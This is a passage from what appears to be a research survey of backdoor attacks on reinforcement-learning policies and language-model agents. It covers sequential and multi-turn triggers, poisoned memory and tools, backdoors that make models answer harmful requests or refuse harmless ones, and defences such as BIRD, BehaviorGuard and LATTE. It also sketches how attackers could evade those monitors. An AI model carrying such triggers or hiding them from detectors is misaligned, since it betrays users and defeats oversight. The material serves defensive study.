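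The extra acceleration made little difference in that test. At constant speeds, the car would have closed the gap in about 1.2 seconds, so a backdoor that only stopped it from braking would have caused nearly the same crash. The attack worked in all 20 simulations with different starting conditions, though they all tested the same trained controller. Without the trigger, the backdoored controller earned an average reward of 468.2, compared with 469.2 for a clean one.

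### Memory in the driving attack

Yu and Liu tested their sequential driving trigger on a highway, on a two-way road where the car has to overtake, and on a roundabout. They counted an attack as successful if the car crashed within a set period after the trigger. They also compared three networks. One had a recurrent layer, one had an attention mechanism that weighs the surrounding vehicles by their relevance, and one had both:

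| Scenario | Attention only | Recurrent layer only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, first trigger | 4% | 39% | 100% |
| Highway, second trigger | 5% | 33% | 100% |
| Two-way road | 0% | 64% | 100% |
| Roundabout | 31% | 79% | 98.5% |

These results support the claim that a sequential trigger needs memory. They also partly substitute for a test with a clean car. The attention-only car received the same poisoned training and faced the same manoeuvres but rarely crashed on the highway or the two-way road, so the attacker's driving alone is not dangerous enough to cause the other cars' crashes.

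The roundabout figures are less informative because crashes were common there anyway. The attention-only car crashed in 36% of roundabout episodes without the trigger, so the trigger may not have caused any of the crashes counted in its 31% "success rate". The car with both mechanisms crashed in 98.5% of episodes with the trigger and 24% without it.

The network with both mechanisms also drove best in most respects. It crashed on the roundabout about half as often as the attention-only network when neither had a backdoor, and it drove faster in all three scenarios. Removing the memory to block this kind of attack would therefore take away much of the car's driving ability.

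Chen and colleagues also attack only one vehicle, though their triggers can involve several. The other vehicles in the trigger belong to the attacker, and the victim has no teammates.

### A backdoor on a real robot

These experiments all ran in simulators, which give the policy precise readings. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, tested backdoors on a physical TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that navigates with a camera and a laser sensor. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor, meant to make the robot turn left, turn right, drive straight or stop. They trained the policies in a simulator and then ran them on the robot.

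Three earlier attacks that had worked well in simulation often failed. With PPO, the single-agent algorithm behind MAPPO, TrojDRL succeeded in 34.5% of trials, and the later methods BadRL and SleeperNets succeeded in 57.0% and 21.3%. With TRPO, a related algorithm, their success rates ranged from 11.9% to 46.5%.

Huang and colleagues argue that these attacks fail because the attacker controls only part of what the robot observes. The patch changes the camera image, but the laser readings depend on where the robot is and what surrounds it. A policy that has learned to respond to a patch combined with certain laser readings may not respond when the readings differ.

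Their own method trains the policy on many different patches from an image-generating model, inserted at the moments that matter most for learning, but the attacker prints only one patch for the real test. This attack succeeded in 83.5% of trials with PPO and 76.3% with TRPO. Without a trigger, the PPO robot reached its goal in 89.1% of trials, compared with 91.1% for a clean robot. When the researchers trained with a single fixed patch instead, the attack's success rate fell to 43.4%.

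In a separate test, Huang and colleagues stopped varying the size, brightness and visibility of the patches during training, and the success rate fell to 56.7%. The drop shows that variety in training helps, but it doesn't show that the laser readings are the reason. Varied patches could also prepare the policy for the way a real camera distorts a printed image. Huang and colleagues could isolate the effect of the laser by repeating the comparison between fixed and varied patches on a robot that navigates by camera alone.

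The study also leaves out how the clean robot responds to the patch. Turning and driving straight are normal in navigation, so a clean robot might sometimes perform the target action by coincidence. A low success rate such as 11.9% is hard to interpret without knowing how often this happens.

None of the robot tests used a sequential trigger, which could be more vulnerable to sensor errors because several observations have to match. If each step of a five-step trigger had an independent 90% chance of registering correctly, the whole sequence would register 59% of the time. The real rate could be higher, because a network may respond to sequences that do not quite fit the formula, as the cars in Chen and colleagues' experiments did.

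## Detecting and suppressing backdoors in learned policies

Defenders usually receive a finished policy without knowing whether it contains a backdoor or what the trigger would be. They therefore look for traces, such as unusual activity inside the network, an input that makes the reward collapse, or a change in how the agent chooses its actions. Researchers designed most of these methods for attacks in which the damage begins as soon as the trigger appears, but in the StarCraft attacks it begins only after the trigger is complete.

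### Unusual activity inside the network

Activation clustering, a method from image classification, is based on the idea that a network can give two pictures the same label for different reasons. For example, it might label one picture "stop sign" because of the sign's shape and another because of a sticker that serves as a trigger. The defender records the outputs of the neurons in the last hidden layer, called activations, and uses them to split the pictures with each label into two clusters. Triggered pictures should end up in a cluster of their own. A related method, spectral signatures, scores each picture by how far its activations lie from the average along the direction in which activations vary most, and triggered pictures should get high scores.

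Fang and colleagues tried both methods on a VDN agent that they had backdoored with BLAST on the 8m map. They collected 28,000 clean samples and 950 poisoned ones and sorted them into six groups, five for movement actions and one for attacks. Neither method separated the poisoned samples from the clean ones. The clusters did not match the actual split between clean and poisoned samples, and both kinds had about the same range of outlier scores.

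The choice of layer may explain part of this failure. The last hidden layer mainly has to represent the chosen action, and a Marine chooses "move west" whether it is sabotaging its team or looking for a better position. The record that the trigger has occurred must be in the recurrent memory, earlier in the network. Yang and colleagues found such a record in a few memory cells of their grid-crossing agent, but the tests on BLAST did not examine that layer. The clustering algorithm is also poorly suited to the task, because it tends to split a large group in two instead of isolating the 3% of samples that are poisoned. The tests show that two standard methods fail, but a trace could still exist elsewhere in the network.

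Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, had more success with a single agent and an instant trigger. Their agent crossed a grid with a river of lava. The backdoored version walked into the lava whenever extra lava squares formed a cross with the river. Lava is normal in this environment, so no part of the trigger looks foreign. The researchers trained simple classifiers on activations from 10,000 episodes without triggers, so a defender needs no examples of the attack. The classifiers detected up to 92% of triggered episodes, with false alarms in 3% of clean ones.

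That false alarm rate could be a problem if triggers are rare. If one episode in 1,000 contained a trigger, only about one alarm in 34 would be real. Vyas and colleagues suggest handing control to a human operator after an alarm, but the operator would then mostly be responding to false alarms.

The same study tested an earlier defence by Bharti and colleagues, which removes the part of each observation that lies outside the "safe subspace" of normal variation. In Breakout, the defence removed a white square from the corner of the screen, but not a trigger that looked like a missing tile in the wall, because tiles often disappear during play. It should remove the split trigger of Gao and colleagues, which lies outside the safe subspace, but would probably leave the StarCraft trigger in place, since each of that trigger's observations is ordinary.

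### Reconstructing the trigger

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *BIRD*, tried to recover the trigger from the agent's value function, which predicts future reward. In a typical backdoor attack, the attacker gives the agent a very high reward for obeying the trigger, so the value function predicts high reward when the trigger is present. BIRD searches for a change $\Delta$ to the agent's observations that raises these predictions as much as possible, favouring small, compact changes.

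The defender then adds $\Delta$ to every observation in a clean environment and calculates

$$\phi = \frac{\bar\eta(\pi, \Delta) - \bar\eta(\pi)}{\eta_{max}}$$

where $\bar\eta(\pi)$ is the policy's average real reward in normal episodes, $\bar\eta(\pi,\Delta)$ is its average with the change, and $\eta_{max}$ is the largest possible difference in reward. With a clean policy, the change should help or do nothing, so $\phi$ is positive or close to 0. With a backdoored policy, the predicted reward rises but the real reward collapses. BIRD flags the policy if $\phi$ is −0.9 or lower. In a separate step, it fine-tunes the policy to remove the backdoor.

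Fang and colleagues ran BIRD's detection step on their nine backdoored StarCraft models. It flagged only two, the VDN model on 3m and the MAPPO model on 2s3z. They report no tests on clean models, so even these two detections might be false alarms.

One explanation for why these backdoors are hard to detect is the delay between the trigger and the damage. Suppose the trigger takes up steps 6 to 10 of a battle and the attack period runs from step 11 to step 30. A detector that looks for a fall in reward during the trigger finds nothing, because the agent is still fighting normally. By the time the reward falls, the enemy unit is behaving normally again, so no unusual input can be connected with the loss. Activation clustering and spectral signatures have the same difficulty because they examine one step at a time, and no single step contains both the full trigger and the response.

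BIRD probably failed for other reasons besides the delay. Its published rule compares rewards over whole episodes, which would include the damage in steps 11 to 30. Fang and colleagues used a different threshold, based on the largest consecutive drops in reward during runs without the reconstructed trigger. BIRD also chooses a change for each observation separately, while the StarCraft trigger needs a particular sequence. Both StarCraft attacks keep the malicious rewards within the normal range, so the value function may not make the unusually high predictions that BIRD looks for.

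Even if BIRD recovered the trigger perfectly, average rewards might not bring $\phi$ down to the −0.9 threshold. With VDN on 8m, the true trigger lowers the backdoored team's average reward from 19.23 to 10.05. If $\eta_{max}$ is 20, the score for a perfect battle, $\phi$ is −0.46. The largest drop among the nine models, with QMIX on 3m, gives −0.85. Using winning rates instead would give values below −0.9 for several of the models.

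*SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) looks for the trigger in failed episodes, from an environment where the attacker may already be showing it. SHINE first picks out the steps that best explain each failure. At those steps, it hides as much of the observation as it can without changing the agent's action, and treats what remains as the trigger. It then retrains the agent to perform well when the trigger appears, while limiting changes to its behaviour when the trigger is absent. A delayed attack could lead SHINE to pick the wrong steps, because those that best explain a lost battle are probably in the attack period, after the trigger has gone.

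### Searching for a trigger by playing against the agent

According to Fang and colleagues, all existing defences assume that the damage starts immediately. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023), which Fang and colleagues mention but did not test, is an exception. It works in two-player competitive games and trains an opponent to minimise the suspect agent's reward. The opponent acts for 10 or 40 steps, depending on the game, then stands still for another 50 while the defender measures the suspect's reward. The wait gives a backdoored agent time to fail, and detection was less accurate in tests with shorter waits.

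Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents of each type in each game and identified all of them correctly, but they had to repeat the search from several random starting conditions. For some of the four-legged "ant" robots, a single search found a trigger only 11.6% of the time, a rate at which 25 independent searches would find one with a probability of 95%. The preprint version, *PolicyCleanse* (2022), lists sensitivity to attackers who adapt to the defence as a limitation, but argues that adapting would make the backdoor less effective and less stealthy.

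Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, replaced the trained opponent with a planner. They also model the problem as a game between two agents, the suspect and an adversary, and look for the adversary's action sequence that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} (-r_t)\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the suspect's reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the number of steps the planner looks ahead.

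The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences and searches mostly among the promising ones. At each point in the tree, it picks a new action for the adversary, either at random or near the best action so far. It simulates the suspect's response, records the loss of reward and passes the best result back up the tree. The defender then replays the best sequences to check that they reliably cause a failure. The method requires a simulator and the ability to run the policy, but no access to the network's weights.

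The researchers tested the planner on races between simulated robots and on a simulated mobile phone network. In the network, the suspect is a controller that assigns phones to base stations, and the adversary is a phone that sends crafted signal measurements. The table shows how often each method found a valid trigger within 1,000 episodes:

| Setting | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
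|---|---|---|---|
| Race, ant robots | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Race, humanoid robots | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Network, backdoor easy to activate | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Network, moderately easy | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Network, hard to activate | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Plan2Cleanse had the biggest advantage when the backdoor was hard to activate, and it found no triggers in clean agents. The ant race was a weak test, since random movements did about as well as PolicyCleanse. Either many different movements activate that backdoor, or the rule for accepting a trigger was too loose.

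Once the planner has found triggers, it can also suppress them during play. If the adversary's action is close to part of a known trigger, the planner simulates several alternatives to the suspect agent's next action and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. With humanoid robots, this raised the win rate in triggered races from 34.7% to 53.3%, compared with 39.7% for PolicyCleanse. With ants, PolicyCleanse did better, reaching 40.3% compared with 31.3% for the planner.

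The humanoid result is higher than the 47.0% a clean agent achieved, so removing the backdoor cannot explain all the improvement. Looking ahead probably helps any agent, and a clean agent with the same planner would have been a fairer comparison. The planner also needs a lot of computation, about 2,000 simulated steps for each action it reconsiders in the robot races.

Chen and colleagues did not test cooperative teams, but a defender could try the same search on a StarCraft squad by letting the planner control an enemy unit. The five-step trigger contains only four moves, each in one of four directions, so the right sequence would be easy to find among the 256 possibilities. But the planner would have to start with the enemy in the right place relative to the right agent, and simulate enough steps after the trigger for the team to begin losing. An enemy can also lower a clean team's reward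 just by fighting well, so the defender would need to check whether the same moves hurt a clean squad.

### Watching for drift in the agent's actions

BehaviorGuard, the defence by Yu, Yin and colleagues, does not try to find the trigger. It measures how far the agent's action probabilities drift from their usual values. The defender first records clean runs and calculates the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of the probability of each action $k$. At each later step, BehaviorGuard works out how many standard deviations each action's current probability is from its mean:

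$$z_k = \frac{p_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k + \epsilon}$$

Here $p_k$ is the current probability of action $k$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The drift score $D_t$ at step $t$ is half the sum of the squares of these standardized deviations over all actions. Suppose an agent has two actions with average probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the probabilities change to 0.35 and 0.65, both are three standard deviations from their averages, and the score is $\frac{1}{2}(9 + 9) = 9$.

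A few very unusual steps may not change the average score much, so BehaviorGuard also calculates a tail statistic. It estimates how common each drift score is and counts the share of steps with rare scores:

$$\text{tail} = \frac{1}{T_s} \sum_{t=1}^{T_s} \mathbf{1}\left[ \hat{f}(D_t) < \tau_{tail} \right]$$

Here $T_s$ is the number of steps in the run, $\hat{f}$ is the estimated density of the drift scores, and the bracket is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The cut-off $\tau_{tail}$ is the 5th percentile of the densities in clean runs. BehaviorGuard expresses the average drift score and the tail statistic as standard deviations from their clean averages, adds them and divides by $\sqrt{2}$. It flags a run if the result exceeds the 95th percentile for clean runs, so about 5% of clean runs will cause a false alarm.

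To suppress a backdoor during play, BehaviorGuard checks whether the drift score has exceeded its own 95th percentile for five steps in a row. If it has, BehaviorGuard replaces each action, with 50% probability, with the one the agent took most often at the same step number in clean runs. The five-step rule prevents a brief fluctuation from causing an intervention, but it also delays the response to a real attack. In a 20-step attack with constant drift, replacement could begin at the fifth step and would affect about 8 of the 20 actions.

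For a team, BehaviorGuard calculates drift separately for each agent and then combines the results. In a cooperative team, an alarm can lead it to replace any member's action, including those of clean teammates. The published algorithm does not specify how to combine the agents' counts of unusual steps. If it takes the average, an alarm requires all the agents to drift for five steps in a row, because no agent's count can exceed five, whereas if it takes the maximum, one backdoored agent is enough to trigger an alarm.

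### How much performance the defences restore

Yu, Yin and colleagues compare defences by a recovery ratio. Their description and published scores correspond to

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{defended} - \text{poisoned}}{\text{clean} - \text{poisoned}}$$

where "poisoned" is the performance with the trigger and no defence, and "defended" is the performance with both. A ratio of 0 means that the defence did nothing, and 1 means that it restored all the lost performance.

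| Defence | Standard attacks | Malicious rewards kept within normal limits | Sequential trigger, one agent | Sequential trigger, cooperative team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 0.883 | 0.641 | 0.737 | 0.817 |
| SHINE | 1.074 | 0.722 | 0.875 | 0.840 |
| BehaviorGuard | 1.054 | 1.090 | 0.981 | 0.953 |

The attack in the last column resembles BLAST but is not BLAST. If such an attack lowered a team's win rate from 95% to 5%, these ratios would correspond to win rates of about 91% with BehaviorGuard, 81% with SHINE and 79% with BIRD. The gap between SHINE and BIRD is too small to mean much, since BIRD's ratio has a reported spread of 0.12.

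BIRD could achieve a ratio of 0.817 yet fail to flag seven of the nine BLAST models because the two tests measure different things. Fang and colleagues tested whether BIRD could detect a backdoor in a policy. Yu, Yin and colleagues measured how well a policy performed after BIRD had fine-tuned it, and fine-tuning can help even when the reconstructed trigger is wrong. When the same group retrained MARNet-attacked teams without a reconstructed trigger, the teams regained 78% to 79% of their lost performance. However, a defender who relied on BIRD's detection step might never start the fine-tuning.

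SHINE's results also vary between studies. Chen, Chin and colleagues could not reproduce its published performance on Atari games, even with the official code and help from its first author, and left it out of their comparison. In tests by Yu, Yin and colleagues, SHINE was among the best defences on Atari games.

BehaviorGuard is the fastest of these methods because it needs no retraining. On four Atari games, preparation and 1,000 test episodes took 35 minutes, compared with 1.3 hours for BIRD and 6.8 hours for SHINE. BehaviorGuard slowed the policy by about 18%.

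### What could weaken BehaviorGuard

The reference actions depend on the step number, not on what is happening in the game. This can work if episodes unfold similarly each time. In Breakout, the agent scored 518 points with both the trigger and the defence, more than the 445 it averaged with neither, which suggests that a fixed list of actions was already a good way to play. If a StarCraft battle takes an unusual turn, the reference action might be to attack an enemy that is already dead. Yu, Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the method may need new clean runs whenever the opponents or the policies change.

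The defender may have no clean policy from which to record those clean runs. Running the suspect policy without the trigger would still provide a baseline for detecting the attack period. But Yu, Yin and colleagues also report that backdoored policies drift slightly even when no trigger is present. A baseline recorded from the suspect policy would include this permanent drift, so the defender could not use the drift to find the backdoor before an attack.

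The evidence that BehaviorGuard works against sequential attacks on teams also comes from a single group. Yinbo Yu, Xueyu Yin and Chunwei Tian co-wrote both BLAST and BehaviorGuard, so they know the attack well, but no independent group has confirmed the result. The attacker in their tests did not try to evade the defence.

Yu, Yin and colleagues leave attackers who try to minimise drift to future work. Such an attacker could penalise the agent during training for departing from its usual action probabilities. This would limit the sabotage, since an agent that always acts normally does no harm. But the backdoored Marine in BLAST does much of its damage by walking, which clean Marines also do, so an attacker might reduce the drift considerably before the attack stopped working. The five-step rule is another weakness, because an agent that returned to normal on every fifth step would never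 have its actions replaced. Training BLAST with a drift penalty could show how much damage remains when the drift is too small to detect.

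## Attacks spread over language-model agents, tools and conversation turns

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model plans, calls tools and reads their results over many steps. The agents in the StarCraft experiments read lists of numbers and cannot send each other messages. Language-model agents read and write text instead, so an attacker can place parts of an attack in a user's questions, a tool's results, an agent's memory or a teammate's messages.

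### How a language-model team works

*Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes the basic loop. Suppose a user asks an agent to find every occurrence of "error" in a log file. The agent writes a thought (it needs to find the file), takes an action (it lists the contents of a directory) and receives an observation (the list). It repeats these steps until the task is done. At step $t$ it chooses an action

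$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a \mid I, H_{t-1})$$

where $I$ is the user's instruction, $H_{t-1}$ is the record of all earlier thoughts, actions and observations, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights.

A language-model agent's text record serves the same purpose as the recurrent memory in a StarCraft policy. A StarCraft agent has to compress everything it has seen into 64 numbers, while a language model can reread the original text as long as the program keeps it. That should make a trigger spread over several steps easier to recognise, because all its parts are in the model's input at once.

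In *Collaborative Shadows*, Zhu and colleagues studied teams in which a manager agent divides the user's task among sub-agents. Each sub-agent has a role, a memory, some private tools and access to a pool of shared tools. The manager has no tools and combines the sub-agents' results into an answer. All the agents run on the same language model, so a backdoor in that model would affect every member of the team, whereas the StarCraft attacks compromise a single unit.

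### Cues in separate conversation turns

Researchers first spread triggers over time in chatbots, where a single model talks to a single user. *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models* (Hao, Yang and Lin, 2024) uses topics as triggers. In one setting, the model refuses a harmful question about robbery but then answers one about drugs. In another, it answers a harmful question about robbery if the user has first asked a harmless question about banks. The model refuses either harmful question on its own.

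The backdoored Vicuna-7B, a chat model with seven billion parameters, behaved as the attacker wanted in 94 of 100 test conversations in the robbery-and-drugs setting and 93 of 100 in the other. A clean model gave harmful answers in 12 and 3 of the same conversations, so the questions alone explain little of the effect.

Hao and colleagues then trained the backdoored model on another 20,000 clean conversations, as a cautious user might. The success rates fell only to 72% and 71%. The attacker had already trained the model on similar clean conversations, so the extra training changed it little.

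*Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor that makes a model refuse harmless requests once two cues have appeared, one in each of the user's first two messages. The idea comes from secret sharing, a cryptographic method that splits a message so that a set number of pieces reveals it and fewer reveal nothing. The model was trained to refuse after both cues and to reply normally after only one. With rare words as cues, the backdoored Mistral-7B refused 99.1% of the time after both cues, but only 3.0% or 0.9% of the time after one, depending on which cue appeared.

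The model had mostly learned to respond to the set of cues regardless of their order. When Tong and colleagues swapped the two cues, the attack still succeeded 69.8% of the time with rare words and 98.4% with personal names. Repeating the first cue in place of the second worked 18.9% of the time with rare words and almost never with names. But with strings optimised by computer search, the repeated cue worked 75.6% of the time, so that model had not really learned to require both cues. As with the simulated cars, the training data lacked the relevant near misses.

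A filter that deletes unusual words cut the success rate of the rare-word attack to 1.7%, but the attack with names still worked 54.6% of the time. Tong and colleagues' own defence compares the model's final word predictions with those of an earlier layer and corrects for the difference, most strongly at the start of the reply. It cut the two attacks' success rates to 14.4% and 12.5% respectively, but slightly reduced the quality of normal answers.

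### Triggers that users never type

These attacks depend on what the user writes, so a defender can look for the trigger in the user's messages. *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the length of the conversation as the trigger, so inspecting the messages doesn't reveal it. The backdoored models answer normally for eight turns and give the attacker's fixed response from the ninth turn on. A model can learn to count turns from the markers that a chat program puts at the start of each one.

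The attacker in this study tampers with the code that calculates the model's errors during training and leaves the training data unchanged, so an organisation that checked every training conversation would find nothing wrong. Across four open models, the attack succeeded on 98.1% of the intended turns, and the models behaved normally on 99.96% of the others.

One nine-turn conversation would usually expose the basic version, whatever the tester wrote, because the backdoor activates almost every time. Lu and colleagues also built a version that requires both a late turn and a particular keyword, which a tester would be much less likely to trigger by chance.

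Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, put the trigger in the model's own reply. The user asks an innocent question whose answer is likely to contain a particular word, such as "dormant" in an answer about volcanoes. The word stays in the conversation history, which the model processes before each reply. If the user next makes a harmful request, the model complies.

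With 5% of the training examples poisoned, the four models complied with 84% to 100% of harmful requests in conversations where the word had appeared. The innocent questions produced the word 22% to 60% of the time. Multiplying the two rates for each model gives a success rate of roughly 22% to 56% for a single attempt, but an attacker can see whether the word has appeared and keep asking until it does.

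The backdoored Gemma model may have partly learned to recognise the topics of the questions meant to produce the trigger word, as well as the word itself. After an ordinary first question, it refused 99% of harmful requests. After a question that was meant to produce the word but did not, it refused only 83%.

### How much poisoned data a backdoor needs

The data in these studies give some idea of how much poisoning a conditional behaviour requires:

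| Study | Poisoned conversations | Share of training data | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues, Vicuna-7B | 2,000 | about 8% | 93–94% |
| Tong and colleagues, Mistral-7B | about 5,000 | 5% | 94–99% |
| Tong and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | about 5,000 | 5% | 63–75% |
| Zhang and colleagues, four models | 50 | 5% | 84–100% |

The shares are similar, but the number of poisoned conversations varies a hundredfold. One person could write fifty examples in a day. Zhang and colleagues paired poisoned examples with matching ones that lacked the trigger word and ended in a refusal, which helps a model learn that the trigger word is the difference that matters.

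The smallest number of poisoned examples, fifty, comes from a training set of only 1,000. The study does not test whether fifty would still work in a set of 100,000, where they would make up 0.05% instead of 5%. Adding clean data while keeping the fifty fixed would show whether the number or the share matters more.

The effect of the poisoned share also depends on the model and the trigger. The rare-word attack needed a share of about 20% on Llama-3-8B to work as well as it did on Mistral-7B at 5%. With names as cues, the success rate on Mistral-7B fell from 97.6% to 85.1% as the share rose from 5% to 20%. Tong and colleagues suggest that the additional examples with a single cue made the model less responsive to the pair.

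### A chain of cues in a shopping agent

In *Chain-of-Trigger*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a backdoor with a three-part trigger, in which the order of the parts matters. Their agent shops on a simulated website, and the attacker wants it to buy the most expensive item. A rare string in the user's instruction sends the agent towards a particular page, text on that page prompts another step, and text on the next page prompts a third.

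Qiu and colleagues explored the website in advance and chose cues from distinctive text already on the pages along the route, so the attacker does not need to add anything to the site. Because each wrong action leads to the page with the next cue, the presence of a later cue is evidence that the earlier steps have happened.

The training data include chains that stop early and cues that appear in the wrong order. In both cases the agent learns to return to the user's task. In tests with 393 shopping sessions, Qiu and colleagues report success rates near 100% on complete chains and false activations near 0% on partial ones.

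This design resembles the five-step StarCraft trigger, but the agent takes the attacker's path at the first cue rather than after the last, and it needs each further cue to stay on that path. An investigator would therefore find each cue close to its effect, without the delay that makes the StarCraft attacks hard to trace.

The backdoored agents also handled unexpected pages better than ordinary agents did, and sometimes did better on normal shopping tasks. Practice at recovering from broken chains probably helped them recover from other surprises. A buyer choosing between agents by test scores might therefore prefer the backdoored one.

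### Tampering with planning, memory or tools

An attacker can also leave the model unchanged and tamper with its inputs at run time. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's work into planning, memory and tool use. The output of each stage becomes part of the agent's input at later steps, so one poisoned document in memory can influence the agent's next plan and its later tool calls.

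Feng and colleagues ran seven existing attacks on agents that answer questions, write code, use websites or drive a simulated car. The attackers wanted the agents, among other things, to give false answers, delete a database, buy the wrong item or suddenly stop the car. Some of the attacks change the model's weights, while others change only its inputs.

With GPT models, the paper reports rates of 43.58% for planning attacks, 77.97% for memory attacks and 60.28% for tool attacks. Its abstract calls these rates of "trigger persistence", but its results list the same numbers as average attack success rates. They measure how often the agent did what the attacker wanted, not how many steps or stages the trigger survived.

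The averages cover two models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, on three of the four tasks. The planning average comes from a single attack, BadChain. The tool average combines two attacks with very different average success rates, 88% for AdvAgent and 33% for DemonAgent. The three memory attacks were more consistent, with averages between 74% and 81%.

All three averages leave out the web task, where attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded only 0 to 9% of the time. Including that task would lower the planning average to about 37%, the memory average to 68% and the tool average to 52%.

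Memory attacks were the most successful in four of the five model families. The Claude model was the hardest to attack, with averages of 10% for planning, 55% for memory and 23% for tools. Memory is a weak point because an agent may retrieve the same poisoned document many times, while a tampered plan may affect only a few steps.

Successful attacks often left the agent's ordinary performance almost unchanged. Under a memory attack called AgentPoison, the coding agent with GPT-4o mini did what the attacker wanted 98% of the time. Its accuracy was 56.7%, compared with 59.0% without an attack, so a team that monitored only completed tasks would barely notice the attack.

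Each attack in this study alters only one stage, so none divides its trigger between stages, although the effects spread through the agent's work. Feng and colleagues record every step of each run, so they could use the same framework to measure persistence directly, for example by deleting the poisoned text after one step and checking whether the agent still carries out the attack.

### A backdoor that counts its peers

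*When Collaboration Becomes a Trigger* (Xiao, Feng and Zhang, 2026) spreads the trigger over the members of a team. Several agents run a poisoned model, which adds a phrase from a secret family of cues to its messages. Each poisoned agent behaves normally until it sees the cue in messages from enough different teammates.

For agent $i$ at turn $t$, the number of visible cues is

$$k_{i,t} = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i(t)} e(m_{j,t})$$

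where $\mathcal{N}_i(t)$ is the set of teammates whose latest messages the agent can see, $m_{j,t}$ is the latest message from teammate $j$, and $e$ is 1 if that message contains a cue and 0 if it does not. The agent follows the attacker's aim when $k_{i,t} \geq T$, where $T$ is the threshold. It never receives this count as a number and has to infer it from the text.

An agent does not count its own message, so with a threshold of three cues, three poisoned agents receive only two cues each and stay dormant, while four receive three each and activate together. Most experiments compare these two cases in a team of eight agents that discuss a question for three rounds and then vote.

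Ordinary training on examples from both sides of the threshold made the attack start too early. With only three poisoned agents, those agents already gave the attacker's answer 24% to 73% of the time. Xiao and colleagues therefore used pairs of conversations that differ by one cue in one teammate's message. They trained the model to prefer the normal answer in the conversation below the threshold and the attacker's answer in the other. They also trained it to arrange its internal states by the number of cues.

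The table shows the results on six sets of questions with this method and the model Qwen2.5-7B. LATTE is a defence from the same paper:

| Question set | Attacker's answer from poisoned agents, three poisoned | Attacker's answer from poisoned agents, four poisoned | Team accuracy, three poisoned | Team accuracy, four poisoned | Team accuracy, four poisoned, with LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 1% | 99% | 76% | 0% | 73% |
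| MMLU | 1% | 96% | 72% | 0% | 69% |
| GSM8K | 1% | 95% | 83% | 0% | 82% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0% | 98% | 91% | 1% | 90% |
| OpenBookQA | 1% | 99% | 85% | 0% | 85% |
| StrategyQA | 0% | 100% | 70% | 0% | 70% |

A separate test supports the claim that the model responds to different teammates and not just to repeated cues. Four cues from one teammate never activated the backdoor on the three question sets tested, but the cues activated it 91% to 100% of the time when they came from different teammates. However, the messages occupied separate places in the text, so the model may be counting places instead of tracking who sent them.

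Team accuracy could collapse without the poisoned agents persuading any of the others, because they made up half the team. If all four gave the same wrong answer and all four clean agents gave the right one, the vote was tied. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the attacker's answer won outright in only 15% of cases, and most of the rest were ties. On CommonsenseQA it won 85% of the time, so the clean agents must often have disagreed or changed their answers. In the StarCraft attacks, by contrast, one agent in eight was enough to make the team lose.

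The attack was also less reliable in other tests. The gap between the activation rates above and below the threshold averaged 55 percentage points across several models, compared with at least 94 in each row of the table. In tests of tool choice, the poisoned agents' use of the attacker's tool rose from 5% to 75% on the InjecAgent benchmark, but only from 3% to 34% on AgentDojo.

The threshold hides the backdoor from someone who tests the model alone or in a team with one or two copies of itself. But a buyer who ran all eight agents on the poisoned model would activate the backdoor at once, because each agent would see seven cues. The design therefore suits a mixed team in which the attacker supplies only some of the members. The cues could also expose the attack, because poisoned agents put one in 99.7% of their messages, including those they send before the threshold is reached. A defender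 could look for phrases that some members use far more often than others.

The trigger comes from several agents, but each poisoned agent still reads all of it.

### Spotting poisoned agents by how their states change

LATTE watches how a model's internal state changes when it reads its teammates' messages. The defender first records these changes in a team of clean agents and finds the few directions that account for most of the variation. At each later round, LATTE calculates how much of an agent's latest change lies outside those directions:

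$$s(v) = \frac{\lVert v - U U^\top v \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $v$ is the standardised change, and $U$ contains the directions that are normal for clean agents. (The published formula adds a small constant to the denominator.) The score is 0 if the change lies entirely within the normal directions and 1 if entirely outside them. Gao and colleagues' Co-Trojan uses a similar division of states to find places to hide a trigger.

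LATTE checks the score before the agent's reply reaches its teammates, and withholds the reply if the score is too high. After two high scores in a row, it excludes the agent from the discussion and the vote.

This restored almost all of the lost accuracy on the six question sets. The main test may favour the defence, because it uses exactly four poisoned agents and each needs to see the other three. Silencing any one puts the rest below the threshold. With six poisoned agents, LATTE would have to silence three to have the same effect.

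LATTE was less effective when the agents used tools. It reduced use of the attacker's tool from 75% to 14% on InjecAgent but only from 34% to 25% on AgentDojo. It flagged 8% to 9% of clean agents at least once in these tests. On InjecAgent it flagged 80% of poisoned agents below the threshold and 66% above it, so it apparently detects a general difference in the retrained model as well as the moment of activation.

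To use LATTE, the defender needs access to the model's internal states and a supply of clean conversations of the same type. A company that rents a model through an online service usually cannot see those states. Xiao and colleagues do not guarantee that LATTE would work against an attacker who trained the model to evade it.

### Fragments hidden in tools

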